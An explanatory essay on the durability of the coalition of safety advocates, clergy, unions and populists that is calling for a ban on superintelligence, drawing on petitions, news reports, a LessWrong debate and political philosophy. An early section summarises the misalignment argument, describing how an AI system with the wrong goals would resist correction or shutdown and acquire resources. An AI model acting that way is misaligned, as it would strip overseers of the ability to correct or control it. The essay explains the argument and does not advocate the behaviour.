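# Whether AI safety coalitions last when their members oppose superintelligence for different reasons

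## Who the allies are and what they agree on

Since 2025 a loose alliance of computer scientists, clergy, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The allies want the prohibition for different reasons. Some expect that people could not control such a system. Others think it would degrade human dignity, take away their members' work, or give more power to a few technology companies they already distrust. If a government addresses one group's complaint, or the group's leaders change their minds, that group may lose its reason for supporting the ban even though the danger that worries its allies remains. It is unclear whether the group would still support the ban, and so how long the agreement can last.

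Much depends on who the allies are and on what, precisely, they have put their names to.

### The misalignment argument

AI safety advocates brought the alliance together. They campaign for limits on AI mainly because they accept the misalignment argument, which goes roughly like this. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust it repeatedly until its outputs score well, but they cannot reliably tell from the result what goals, if any, the training has produced. So a system can do well in training and still pursue something its makers did not intend. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because people notice and correct it. But a system will get further with almost any goal if nobody switches it off or alters it, and if it has more money, computers and influence. A system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction,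 and one that can plan better than the best humans might well succeed. The advocates conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to give it the right goals and how to check that they have done so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By spring 2026, groups with the same fear were coaching online video makers to spread it, including some who usually covered romance novels or climate change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Many people reject the argument, including Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who has dismissed talk of existential risk from AI.

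On this argument, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be equally dangerous whether it belonged to a charity, an elected government or Elon Musk. The other blocs (groups within the coalition whose members share a main reason for joining) mostly object to something else.

### The other blocs and their reasons

Religious groups tend to base their opposition on human dignity. Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum about one of the alliance's meetings, describes participants who held that being a person rests on vulnerability, dependence on others and love as well as on reasoning. They feared that chatbots that mimic intimacy wear down people's sense of worth. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, makes a related complaint. In a statement included in Chase Hardin's press release *This is What it Means to be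 Pro-Human* (2026), he accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. An objection like this would apply even to a superintelligence that did everything its makers asked.

The populist right, the part of the American right that distrusts large technology firms and elites, had a grievance against those firms before the debate over AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, complaining in a press release that the "same Big Tech billionaires" who threw Trump off their platforms and silenced doubters about Covid now want a free hand to develop dangerous AI. Joe Allen came to the subject through transhumanism, the idea of merging humans with machines. Spitfire News reported that he spent five years discussing it on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's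 former strategist Steve Bannon.

For left populists, the main problem with AI is who owns and controls it. The campaign group Ekō urges its supporters to oppose a race between "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", and warns in its appeal for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that AI is putting everything at risk to enrich people who are already rich. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, criticizes the maldistribution of wealth and contempt for the idea that protection comes before profit. Unions share many of these concerns but put more emphasis on their members' jobs. The American Federation of Teachers also worries about how AI affects children in school.

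These are the main reasons, and people hold more than one. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, calls superintelligent machines immoral and also says that nobody knows how to control them. Minsky complains that AI executives no longer even react to an existential threat. Spitfire News reported that at a New York town hall in March 2026, organisers suggested to a mostly liberal audience that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, while audience members talked about entry-level jobs and about patients who consult chatbots instead of a therapist. It is hard to tell from a signature, or even from a quotation, which reason matters most to someone. Other observers also group people differently. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts six factions in AI politics, including AI Safety, AI Populists and MAGA Populists, but has no separate faction for churches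 or unions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, convened most of these people. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for six months. The laboratories did not pause. FLI's next big petition was blunter, calling for a ban on superintelligence. FLI's copy of the launch release is dated 27 March 2026, but the petition launched months earlier. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) appeared on 22 October 2025.

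The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls, in its single operative sentence, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public also gives its "strong" support.

Reasons appear only in a paragraph labeled "Context", above that sentence. The paragraph lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security, and finally possible human extinction. The list is unranked, and there is no mention of who holds these views, only that the pursuit of superintelligence "has raised concerns". A signer can accept the demand without sharing any of the concerns, or can sign because of one and think the rest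 are overblown.

The demand still rests on some premises. Its first condition, that scientists agree superintelligence is safe, comes more or less directly from the misalignment argument, since a solution to the control problem would meet it. The second, that the public wants superintelligence, gives weight to the view that the companies have no right to decide alone. Neither condition reflects the view that superintelligence is wrong in itself. If both were met, the prohibition would lapse but the moral objection would remain. To keep the prohibition in place, people with that objection would have to persuade the public not to want superintelligence.

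Signers already differed on this point at the launch, as their remarks in Hardin's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, show. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, spoke of what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt seems to have been thinking of something else. He complained of AI that grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and earns fortunes from advertising, and said that this is what technology companies mean by "superintelligence".

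The public divides in a similar way. In a poll that FLI released with the Statement, 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% wanted to wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer is a newsletter whose publisher receives money from FLI. The two groups give the same answer to a question about a ban today, but they would disagree if there were convincing proof of safety.

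Counts of signatures on the Statement vary because the list kept growing. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 in the first days, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000. By July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō.

The Statement's brevity made all this possible, but it does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or in which countries. It also does not specify who decides that a consensus exists, or what share of the public counts as buy-in. The definition of superintelligence is inconsistent too. The Statement's context paragraph defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the release uses "most", which would bring the prohibition into force sooner.

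### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The alliance's second text is much longer, and its drafters negotiated it face to face. After several workshops, including a trial meeting in Manhattan, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to ratify the text. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) dates the gathering to "early January", but the Future of Life Institute's text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates it to 26–28 January. The institute published the declaration on 4 March.

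According to Nguyen, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into a room with conservative academics, church leaders, union officials and the progressives who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, said this was deliberate because, in her experience, corporate interests come to dominate any meeting that includes them. This was a break with FLI's past. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the 23 principles that came out of its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California.

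Agreement came quickly, and 94% of those present approved even the least popular position. That figure is striking for such a group, but it should be discounted somewhat because the hosts had picked the guests, the likeliest objectors were absent, and drafters had already revised the wording. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, took part in the drafting but did not go to New Orleans. She was frank about the strategy, saying that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that a bloc of unions, religious organisations and some allies from the other party would make them nervous.

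The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control over AI; limits on concentrated power; the protection of children, families and communities; personal freedom; and holding AI companies accountable for the harm they do. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34, probably because the Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting lists one principle, on honesty about what AI systems can do, under two themes.

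Each bloc can find a theme that suits it. AI safety advocates would recognise the first, with its off-switches and its rule against systems that can resist shutdown. The second, against monopolies and bailouts, suits left populists and unions, and the third, on family, faith communities and children, suits religious groups. The fourth protects free speech and religious practice, which the populist right values, and data rights, which civil-liberties groups have wanted for years. The prohibition on superintelligence is one of the 33 principles, and its wording differs slightly from the Statement's. It requires scientists to agree that development "can be done" safely, while the Statement requires them to agree that it "will be done" safely. The principle's condition is easier to meet, because developers could still be careless even if safe development is possible.

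The declaration separates its demands from its reasons more than the Statement does. The reasons are in a preamble, signed only by FLI, about a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. The other signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles". Most of those principles are demands without reasons, such as the one against legal personhood for AI systems, but a few include a reason. The reason given against monopolies is that they "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", wording a socialist would be unlikely to use. The clause on family and community bonds refers to the relationships that "give life meaning".

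The document doesn't make the misalignment argument. The preamble names dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy, national security, childhood and faith, but the word "extinction" never appears in the document. The principles require human control without explaining why a system might escape it. The document also omits subjects on which the signers would probably have disagreed. No principle covers China, whether Washington may override the states' AI laws, or how to share the wealth that AI creates, beyond stating that people should share it "broadly". Allen told Nguyen that the group readily agreed on limits to autonomous weapons, yet the only weapons the text mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

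The first signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) counted more than 40 organisations at the release. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 313, along with a little over 900 individuals. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed and added a supplement giving its own reasons. Early reports instead listed the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which is a separate body.

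Some of those involved regard the differences as harmless. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, believes everyone worried about AI is on the same side, "regardless of their reason for concern", according to one participant's biography on the meeting page.

### Humans First

Running an organisation together takes more cooperation than signing a text together. Humans First, an advocacy group that launched in March 2026, tried it with a right wing under Kremer and a left wing under Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying nonprofit, incubated the group and gave it a start-up loan, as NBC News reported in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Both wings asked politicians to refuse the AI industry's money. McCoy told the New York town hall that he would gladly fight his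 new partners on other issues, so long as it was "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

The arrangement did not last the year. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that it had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different words and work in completely different ways. She did not say that either side's reasons for opposing the companies had changed, though the Examiner added that not everyone found her explanation sufficient. By October the group was conservative-led and had an "America First AI Policy". The policy includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*), neither of which is in the Statement or the declaration.

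## The argument over whether such allies can be trusted

Six months before Humans First launched, AI safety advocates were arguing about whether an alliance with the populist right could last. The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, held in Washington in early September 2025, prompted the argument. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* describes it as a premier event for the "postliberal right", whose speakers spent much of the three days attacking familiar enemies such as wokeness, Marxism and mass immigration. They also attacked the technology industry. Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* reported that nearly half the panels dealt with technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the companies behind it.

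### Miller's talk

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke on a panel called "AI and the American Soul". He calls himself a conservative and had spent years on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety advocates debate. In his talk, which he later posted there as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025), he argues that superintelligence would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

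Miller began his talk with a short version of the misalignment argument and put the chance of human extinction at well over 50%. But he had noticed that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of San Francisco. Nobody would have a job, and every family would live on payments from the state. Young people would prefer artificial lovers to spouses, and engineers would worship their creation as a god. Miller wanted governments to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere through regulation and treaties, and he wanted the public to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

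Later that day he confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments. Sankar answered in terms the audience would like, agreeing that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in AI. But he said that AI was a uniquely American achievement and need not lead to a transhumanist future. Nguyen found that hardly anyone seemed to agree with Sankar by the end of the conference. Bannon closed the event by conceding that AI might have tremendous benefits, then compared its dangers to a bottomless pit and questioned whether the people building it were loyal to the United States.

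Miller wrote that AI safety advocates mostly leaned left and were wasting an opportunity by ignoring possible allies in the party that then controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### Why dr_s expected the support to vanish

On 8 September the user Remmelt (2025) posted excerpts from Nguyen's article to LessWrong under the article's title. Miller did not publish the text of his talk until three days later, and he complained that people were judging it without having read or seen it.

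One of his critics, a commenter called dr_s, made the case against relying on the populist right. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the populist right's complaint is that AI systems have the wrong politics, for instance that they hold "woke" values.
2. A company can change a chatbot's politics cheaply. Musk had already tried with Grok, his company's chatbot, and dr_s expected Altman to do the same at OpenAI if it helped the company survive.
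3. Most of the people who complained would then be satisfied, although nobody would be any closer to controlling a superintelligence.
4. The movement is also more loyal to Trump than to any principle. If he decided that AI was good, a large share of the remaining allies would leave together.
5. An alliance with the movement is therefore not worth what it costs.

dr_s accepted that some individuals would stick to their principles, but thought they would be too few to matter. There was a moral objection too, since dr_s believed that the administration was breaking the law and that its allies would be complicit. But dr_s was willing to put that aside if human survival was at stake, which left the question of whether the support would last.

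The points about chatbots and Trump are independent. Populists could follow Trump even if they rejected every concession from the companies, and a conservative chatbot could satisfy them even if they ignored Trump.

dr_s relied partly on the quotations in Nguyen's article, and these support the point about chatbots less than one might expect. Another commenter listed the complaints in the article, about a dozen in all. Only one is clearly about political bias, the complaint that technology firms suppress conservative ideas. A company could deal with a few more by changing its products, such as those about sexual chatbots, addictive design and the effect of AI on schoolchildren. It could not so easily deal with mass unemployment, transhumanism or rule by an unaccountable elite. A company that promised never to replace workers would be giving up much of what it hopes to sell.

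A list like this doesn't show how much each complaint matters to the people who make it. Someone might mention unemployment and transhumanism but be angry mainly about censorship, and that person would be easy to satisfy. A Christian AI tutor would answer part of Miller's complaint about education and almost none of the rest. But his talk is weak evidence of what other Trump supporters care about most, because, as a commenter called ChristianKl pointed out, Miller was atypical in already belonging to the AI safety community.

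Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House who also spoke at the conference, told Nguyen that social conservatives had trusted Grok more than other chatbots. Musk lost their goodwill when he released a feature for generating pornography. So conservative politics had won Grok some trust, as dr_s would expect, but not enough to survive a different kind of offence. Musk might have regained that trust by withdrawing the feature, but he would have had to give up whatever it earned, and a company that wants to please social conservatives may have to make several such sacrifices at once.

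Ball's worry was almost the reverse of dr_s's. He thought one could have a reasonable discussion with conservatives about making chatbots safer for children, but not with people whose real aim was "a sort of religious war" against technologists. Such people would be hard to buy off. But their hostility, as he described it, was towards an industry and might not extend to a superintelligence that the government built, or that a company they trusted built for it.

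### One leader, many followers

dr_s called Trump a "single point of failure", an engineer's term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine. The danger is easy to miss if one looks only at how likely each ally is to leave. Suppose that ten groups support a ban and that each has a one-in-ten chance of dropping out in a given year. If they decide independently, advocates should expect to lose one group, and the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten follow one leader, who has a one-in-ten chance of changing sides. Advocates still lose one group on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they lose everybody at once.

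These numbers are invented, and the second case assumes that every group obeys. The conference gave a reason to doubt that assumption. Trump had already backed Stargate, an enormous project to build AI data centres, though dr_s wrote as if he had yet to take a side. Nguyen reported that his backing did not sway the speakers. But approving a project is a mild signal, and Trump had not told his supporters that opposing AI was disloyal. The speakers also had their own podcasts, institutes and Senate seats, so they could disagree with him more easily than someone who mostly learns about AI from his speeches.

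### The exception for churches

dr_s would "definitely" have joined forces with the Catholic Church, and trusted it to be fairly coherent about AI. American Christian groups would do as well, provided that Christianity was what mainly drove them. A comment that also appears to be by dr_s gives the reason: religious leaders would treat human dignity as a core principle, while many of the people in Nguyen's article sounded annoyed that chatbots took the other side in the culture war.

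The Catholic Church also has a single leader, so that can't be the whole problem. The difference must be that doctrine constrains a pope, while nothing comparable constrains Trump. This is plausible, but dr_s also assumes that the doctrine leads to a ban. Miller quoted Pope Leo XIV as saying that AI poses new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice, and labor". A church might hold that view consistently and still want strict rules for superintelligence instead of a ban.

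Religious allies are also hard to separate from populist ones, and dr_s admitted that they overlap. Priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings at the conference, and Miller thought most of the audience would have called themselves Christian. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who opened it, said that there was "no such thing as a transhuman conservative". She spoke as a leading figure of the populist right, but her reason is close to the one that dr_s trusted when it came from a church. One could tell which loyalty is stronger only by seeing what such people do when Trump and their faith conflict.

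### The replies

Most of the replies came from people who cared about little except stopping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a capable person can. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, appears to have written the bluntest. One critic pointed out that national conservatives would not support technical safety research, work on the welfare of AI systems or several other causes popular on the forum. Habryka replied that hardly any of this mattered compared with "just not building AGI". Another commenter said allies don't have to agree about everything and welcomed support for a halt "for whatever reason".

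This is right about a single vote, which counts the same whatever the voter's reason. But it assumes that these people supported a halt. The critic thought most of their complaints were grounds for limiting the use of AI, in schools or workplaces for example, rather than its development. A ban on chatbots in classrooms would leave laboratories free to build superintelligence. Miller had asked for a complete shutdown, but other speakers accepted that AI was here to stay and might do some good. The critic's doubt was reasonable in September 2025, but it became weaker, at least about Bannon, when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence the following month.

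The other difficulty is how long allies will stay. The comment apparently by dr_s granted that allies may disagree on other things, but said they need some confidence that their shared interests will persist, unless they only want to gain as much time as possible before the betrayal. That exception is quite broad, since an ally who will leave in a year can still help in a vote next month. Even the critic of national conservatives thought they could break ties in single campaigns, such as the fight against a proposed federal moratorium on AI regulation. A permanent ban is different because its supporters must keep defending it for as long as somebody wants to build superintelligence.

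Another commenter compared the situation to the United States' alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War: "You hold your nose and shake their hand." The comparison shows that allies with incompatible beliefs can achieve something enormous together. But Stalin had made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and stayed out of the war against Germany until Hitler invaded in 1941. After that he could not easily leave, because the enemy was in his country. The populist right is not in that position unless its members believe that superintelligence threatens them directly, and a company or a president can still offer them a deal. The wartime alliance also had a definite end, Germany's surrender, and fell apart soon afterwards, whereas a ban on superintelligence has no equivalent end date.

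Miller replied by asking how many Trump supporters dr_s had actually talked to about AI safety. He suspected that dr_s was relying on how the mainstream press portrays them. dr_s answered that the evidence was the quotations in the article and the movement's behaviour on other issues. Miller had certainly met more of the people concerned, and he reported many good conversations over the three days. But the roughly 1,200 people registered for the conference included government staff and leading figures from conservative media, and those who wanted to discuss superintelligence with Miller were probably not typical even of that group. Conversations also show what people think now, while dr_s was making a claim about what they would do after Trump changed his mind, which few people can predict about themselves. The movement's record on other issues is more relevant, but dr_s did not give any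 examples.

The advocates also disagreed about how useful the alliance was. One commenter argued that conservatives had far more power than the left-leaning researchers who study bias in AI, and so made better partners. The critic replied that this faction of conservatives was noisy but weak, and had lost to Republican hawks over strikes on Iran. Neither argument about power shows whether these conservatives would be reliable allies. In 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants, in which case even unreliable allies may be better than none.

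Conservatives also have to trust the safety advocates. One participant warned that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted these people as allies, and that conservatives could largely dictate the terms. Miller's talk may not have helped. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong member, objected that it demonised everyone associated with building AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had named Rationalists, as many people on LessWrong call themselves, among those waiting for an AI god. Sotala expected a sympathetic listener to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that moral stigma was AGI opponents' main power, and that much technical safety work only made the companies look responsible. Listeners who believed him might support a ban but ignore the safety advocates when deciding what it should cover.

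### Whether nationalists would back a treaty

A ban in one country does not stop the others, and the misalignment argument applies to a Chinese superintelligence as much as to an American one, so a ban needs some kind of international limit. The usual proposal is for governments to control the supply and use of the specialised chips that train AI. The critic of national conservatives did not expect them to push for such an arrangement with China, since some of them want the United States to leave the United Nations.

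This assumes that people who dislike international institutions dislike all international agreements. Ronald Reagan took the United States out of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. A nationalist could consistently prefer a bargain between two governments to a global regulator. But a nationalist who could accept a treaty might not campaign for one.

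Miller had tried to answer the objection in his talk. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building the weapon, whatever the other side does, so neither can trust the other to stop. Miller said superintelligence is different because the two countries are "racing off a cliff". Whoever builds it will lose control of it, and everyone will be worse off. Once both governments understand this, he argued, neither is tempted to cheat.

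The reasoning works if both governments accept the misalignment argument. But an ally who thinks superintelligence would obey its owner and destroy jobs may want nobody to build it, yet much prefer an American one to a Chinese one. Given those beliefs, if China seems to be cheating, it makes sense for America to build first. So Miller's answer on China depends on the misalignment argument, which he had moved past quickly because audiences did not respond to it. People who think superintelligence is wrong in itself are a partial exception, since they have a reason not to build it even if China does. Toscano took something like this view at the conference when he complained that the government was asking Americans to give up everything to beat China, including a happier future for their children.

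### What each side should expect to see

Most of this dispute is about what people will do in circumstances that had not yet arisen in September 2025, so the two sides' claims can be checked against later events. Neither side wrote down formal forecasts, but their arguments imply different predictions.

| Event | If the sceptics are right | If the defenders are right |
|---|---|---|
| A company or government answers a conservative complaint, for example about political bias or sexual chatbots | Many of the people who complained lose interest in limits on superintelligence | They keep supporting limits, because they have other reasons |
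| Trump openly opposes limits on AI and presses his supporters to agree | Support falls quickly across the populist right | Most supporters keep their position, as the NatCon speakers did after Stargate |
| Religious bodies come under the same pressure | They change their position much less than the populist right does | They and the populist right both hold |
| Officials say that limits would let China win | Nationalists abandon international limits, and perhaps domestic ones | Nationalists go on supporting a ban and accept a treaty to enforce it |

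A fair test of these allies has to track their support for limits on superintelligence rather than their anger at technology companies, because either could fade while the other lasted. It also has to cover a period when the danger stays roughly the same. If researchers found a convincing way to control superintelligence, an ally who then stopped supporting the ban would not be unreliable, and many AI safety advocates would stop supporting it too.

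dr_s estimated that "a huge chunk" of the allies would follow Trump, which is too vague to be clearly wrong. If a fifth of them left, both sides could claim to have been right. It would help to compare support among the populist right with support among people who don't take their lead from Trump, such as union members, over the same months. If support fell equally in both groups, something other than Trump would probably be the cause. Public figures and ordinary voters also need separate counts, because Bannon could keep demanding a ban long after most of his listeners had stopped caring, and a list of signatures would not show that they had lost interest.

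## How agreement without shared reasons can hold or fail

People who support a ban for the wrong reason can still support it for a long time, although dr_s's case against the populist right assumes they won't. Someone who refuses beef because killing cattle is wrong and someone who refuses it because cattle warm the climate can share a kitchen for decades. But if a breeder produced cattle that emitted no methane, the second person might start eating beef. Their different reasons would do no harm until something happened that mattered to only one of them.

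Philosophers, lawyers and economists have all studied agreements of this sort, and they differ over how much the reasons matter.

### Truces and principles

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay united for generations when its citizens will never agree about religion or the purpose of life. His answer depends on distinguishing two ways of agreeing.

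Rawls compares a *modus vivendi*, or truce, to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. The negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and each state keeps to them out of self-interest, which includes its interest in being known for honouring treaties. But both would still pursue their goals at the other's expense if they could, so the treaty lasts only as long as circumstances make it worth keeping.

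In an *overlapping consensus*, each party supports the agreement from its own moral view. Rawls imagines three people who all support a constitution that protects basic liberties. One has a religious faith that requires toleration. Another follows a philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, which prizes autonomy or individuality. The third has no such wider doctrine but thinks political values like fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. They disagree about why the constitution is good, and Rawls sees no difficulty in that, since "different premises may lead to the same conclusions". He compares the shared principles to theorems, which mathematicians can often prove in more than one way.

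To tell the two apart, Rawls asks whether a party would keep supporting the agreement if that party became strong enough to do without it. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, toleration would have ended as soon as either side became dominant. They had far more in common than Rawls's believer and his follower of Kant, but the belief they shared about rulers made their agreement unstable. Whether parties share reasons therefore doesn't determine whether their agreement is stable.

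### If each bloc were in charge

Rawls's test, adapted to the superintelligence ban, is whether each bloc would still want the ban if it won control of the government and the leading AI companies.

A Christian who thinks superintelligence is an affront to human dignity would object just as much to one built by Christians. In theory, AI safety advocates would also object to one they owned, because it would be no easier to control, though people who run a laboratory may come to trust themselves more than they should. Someone on the left who objects only to private ownership might welcome a public superintelligence. Someone on the right who objects only to the companies' hostility to conservatives would have little left to object to if conservatives ran the companies. So the coalition is an overlapping consensus for some members and a *modus vivendi* for others. Many members, like Johnnie Moore,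 have several reasons at once and fall somewhere in between.

Rawls claims stability only for as long as the parties keep their views. The test addresses his worry about shifts in power, but dr_s worried that a leader would persuade people to revise their views, or that a company would fix what they were complaining about. A moral reason does not fully protect against either. A trade unionist may sincerely believe that everyone deserves decent work, and would keep believing it in government, yet might stop supporting the ban if AI turned out to create good jobs. An ally is reliable only if their reason continues to apply for as long as the danger does, and a moral reason may not.

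Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy. He accepted that groups working within those institutions can often cooperate because their interests happen to coincide, so by his account a campaign for one law doesn't need an overlapping consensus. Thrasher and Vallier (2018) make a similar distinction in *Political Stability in the Open Society*. They want constitutional rules to be stable but ordinary laws to stay open to challenge, so that a society can replace a law with a better one. The superintelligence ban would be an ordinary law or treaty in form, but its supporters want it to hold like a constitutional guarantee until its conditions are met. A truce among them could therefore be enough to pass the ban without being enough to keep it in force.

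Rawls thought a truce could grow into something better, as he supposed toleration did after the Reformation. People first accept the arrangement reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil war. Most of them have never worked out exactly what their religion or philosophy implies about politics, so they have room to come to value the arrangement for what it does for them. If they later notice that it conflicts with their doctrine, they may well adjust the doctrine. Trust also grows as each side sees the other keep its word. Rawls suggests that it is hard to believe people are damned after cooperating fairly with them for a long time.

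This gives AI safety advocates some reason for hope. A parent who joined the coalition because of chatbots might come to care about the ban itself. But Rawls was describing a process that takes generations, and Humans First's left-right partnership did not last a year. The process also depends on people benefiting from a working arrangement. Toleration gave them peace, which anyone could notice. A coalition that has not yet won a ban has much less to offer its members, and even a successful ban's benefits would be harder to notice, because it would mostly keep something from happening.

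### Whether allies can count on one another

An agreement can also collapse without anyone's reasons changing. An earlier paper, *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier, 2013), treats stability as a problem of mutual assurance and illustrates it with a game in which two groups each decide whether to honour an agreement. If both honour it, each gets a payoff of 4. A group that does not honour it gets 3 whatever the other does, and a group that honours it alone gets 2.

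Both groups would prefer to honour the agreement together. If one group puts the chance that the other will cooperate at *q*, honouring the agreement is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to it on average, which is more than the 3 it would get by leaving only if *q* is above one half. If each group thinks the other will probably leave, both leave, although each would have stayed if it had trusted the other. Political allies face a similar problem. A progressive who has spent months defending an alliance with Steve Bannon looks foolish if Bannon then drops the cause, and so may prefer to leave first.

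Rawls, in his later work, wanted citizens to reassure each other that they were committed to shared principles by justifying basic political decisions in terms everyone could accept. He also came to allow religious and other private arguments, as long as acceptable ones followed in due course. Thrasher and Vallier object that if an opponent of abortion, for example, gives both sectarian and public arguments, listeners cannot easily tell whether that person accepts the shared principles. They call such statements "cheap talk", a game theory term for communication that is easy to make and binds nobody.

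A signature on a petition is close to cheap talk. It still has some value, because experiments that Thrasher and Vallier cite found that people generally cooperate more if they can talk beforehand, and more still if they feel they belong to the same group. But the benefit of talking shrank as the number of interactions grew. An ally who has spent money on the campaign or criticised a friendly politician over it has given better evidence of commitment than one who has only signed both of FLI's texts.

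Thrasher and Vallier's own solution doesn't require shared reasoning. People can act on their separate reasons and still coordinate if they all respond to the same signal, which Thrasher and Vallier call a choreographer. Drivers can coordinate by traffic lights, for example, without knowing why anyone else is on the road. Thrasher and Vallier argue that such coordination survives disagreement better than consensus does. Fryfogle (2018), in *The Fragility of Convergence*, replies that deep disagreement would undermine assurance here too.

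A published demand can work as the signal for the AI coalition, because every group can see what the others have agreed to ask for. A president can also be a signal, but if part of the coalition follows him, he can lead that part out as easily as in, which is the single point of failure that dr_s feared.

### Agreements that leave the theory out

Judges have to decide cases even if they will never agree about the purpose of law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that they do this by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no deeper theory than the case requires. Three judges might all order a factory to pay for poisoning a river, one to compensate the victims, another to deter other factories and the third to follow precedent. Their judgment needs to settle only that the owner is liable. Sunstein advises people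 who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that people often do the reverse, agreeing on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what it covers. Such phrases make it possible to write constitutions, but they postpone the argument until somebody has to apply them. The Statement on Superintelligence contains both kinds of agreement. Its demand for a prohibition is fairly particular, but its conditions for lifting it, "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", are abstract, so the signers have postponed their argument about when the prohibition should end.

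Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy before the present coalition existed. Researchers then seemed divided between those who worked on existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more capable future systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the two camps set aside their theoretical dispute and cooperate on particular policies. They thought this made sense where the dispute looked unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent. For example, both camps could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect public debate now and the other because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle later dangers badly. They also suggested limits on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years.

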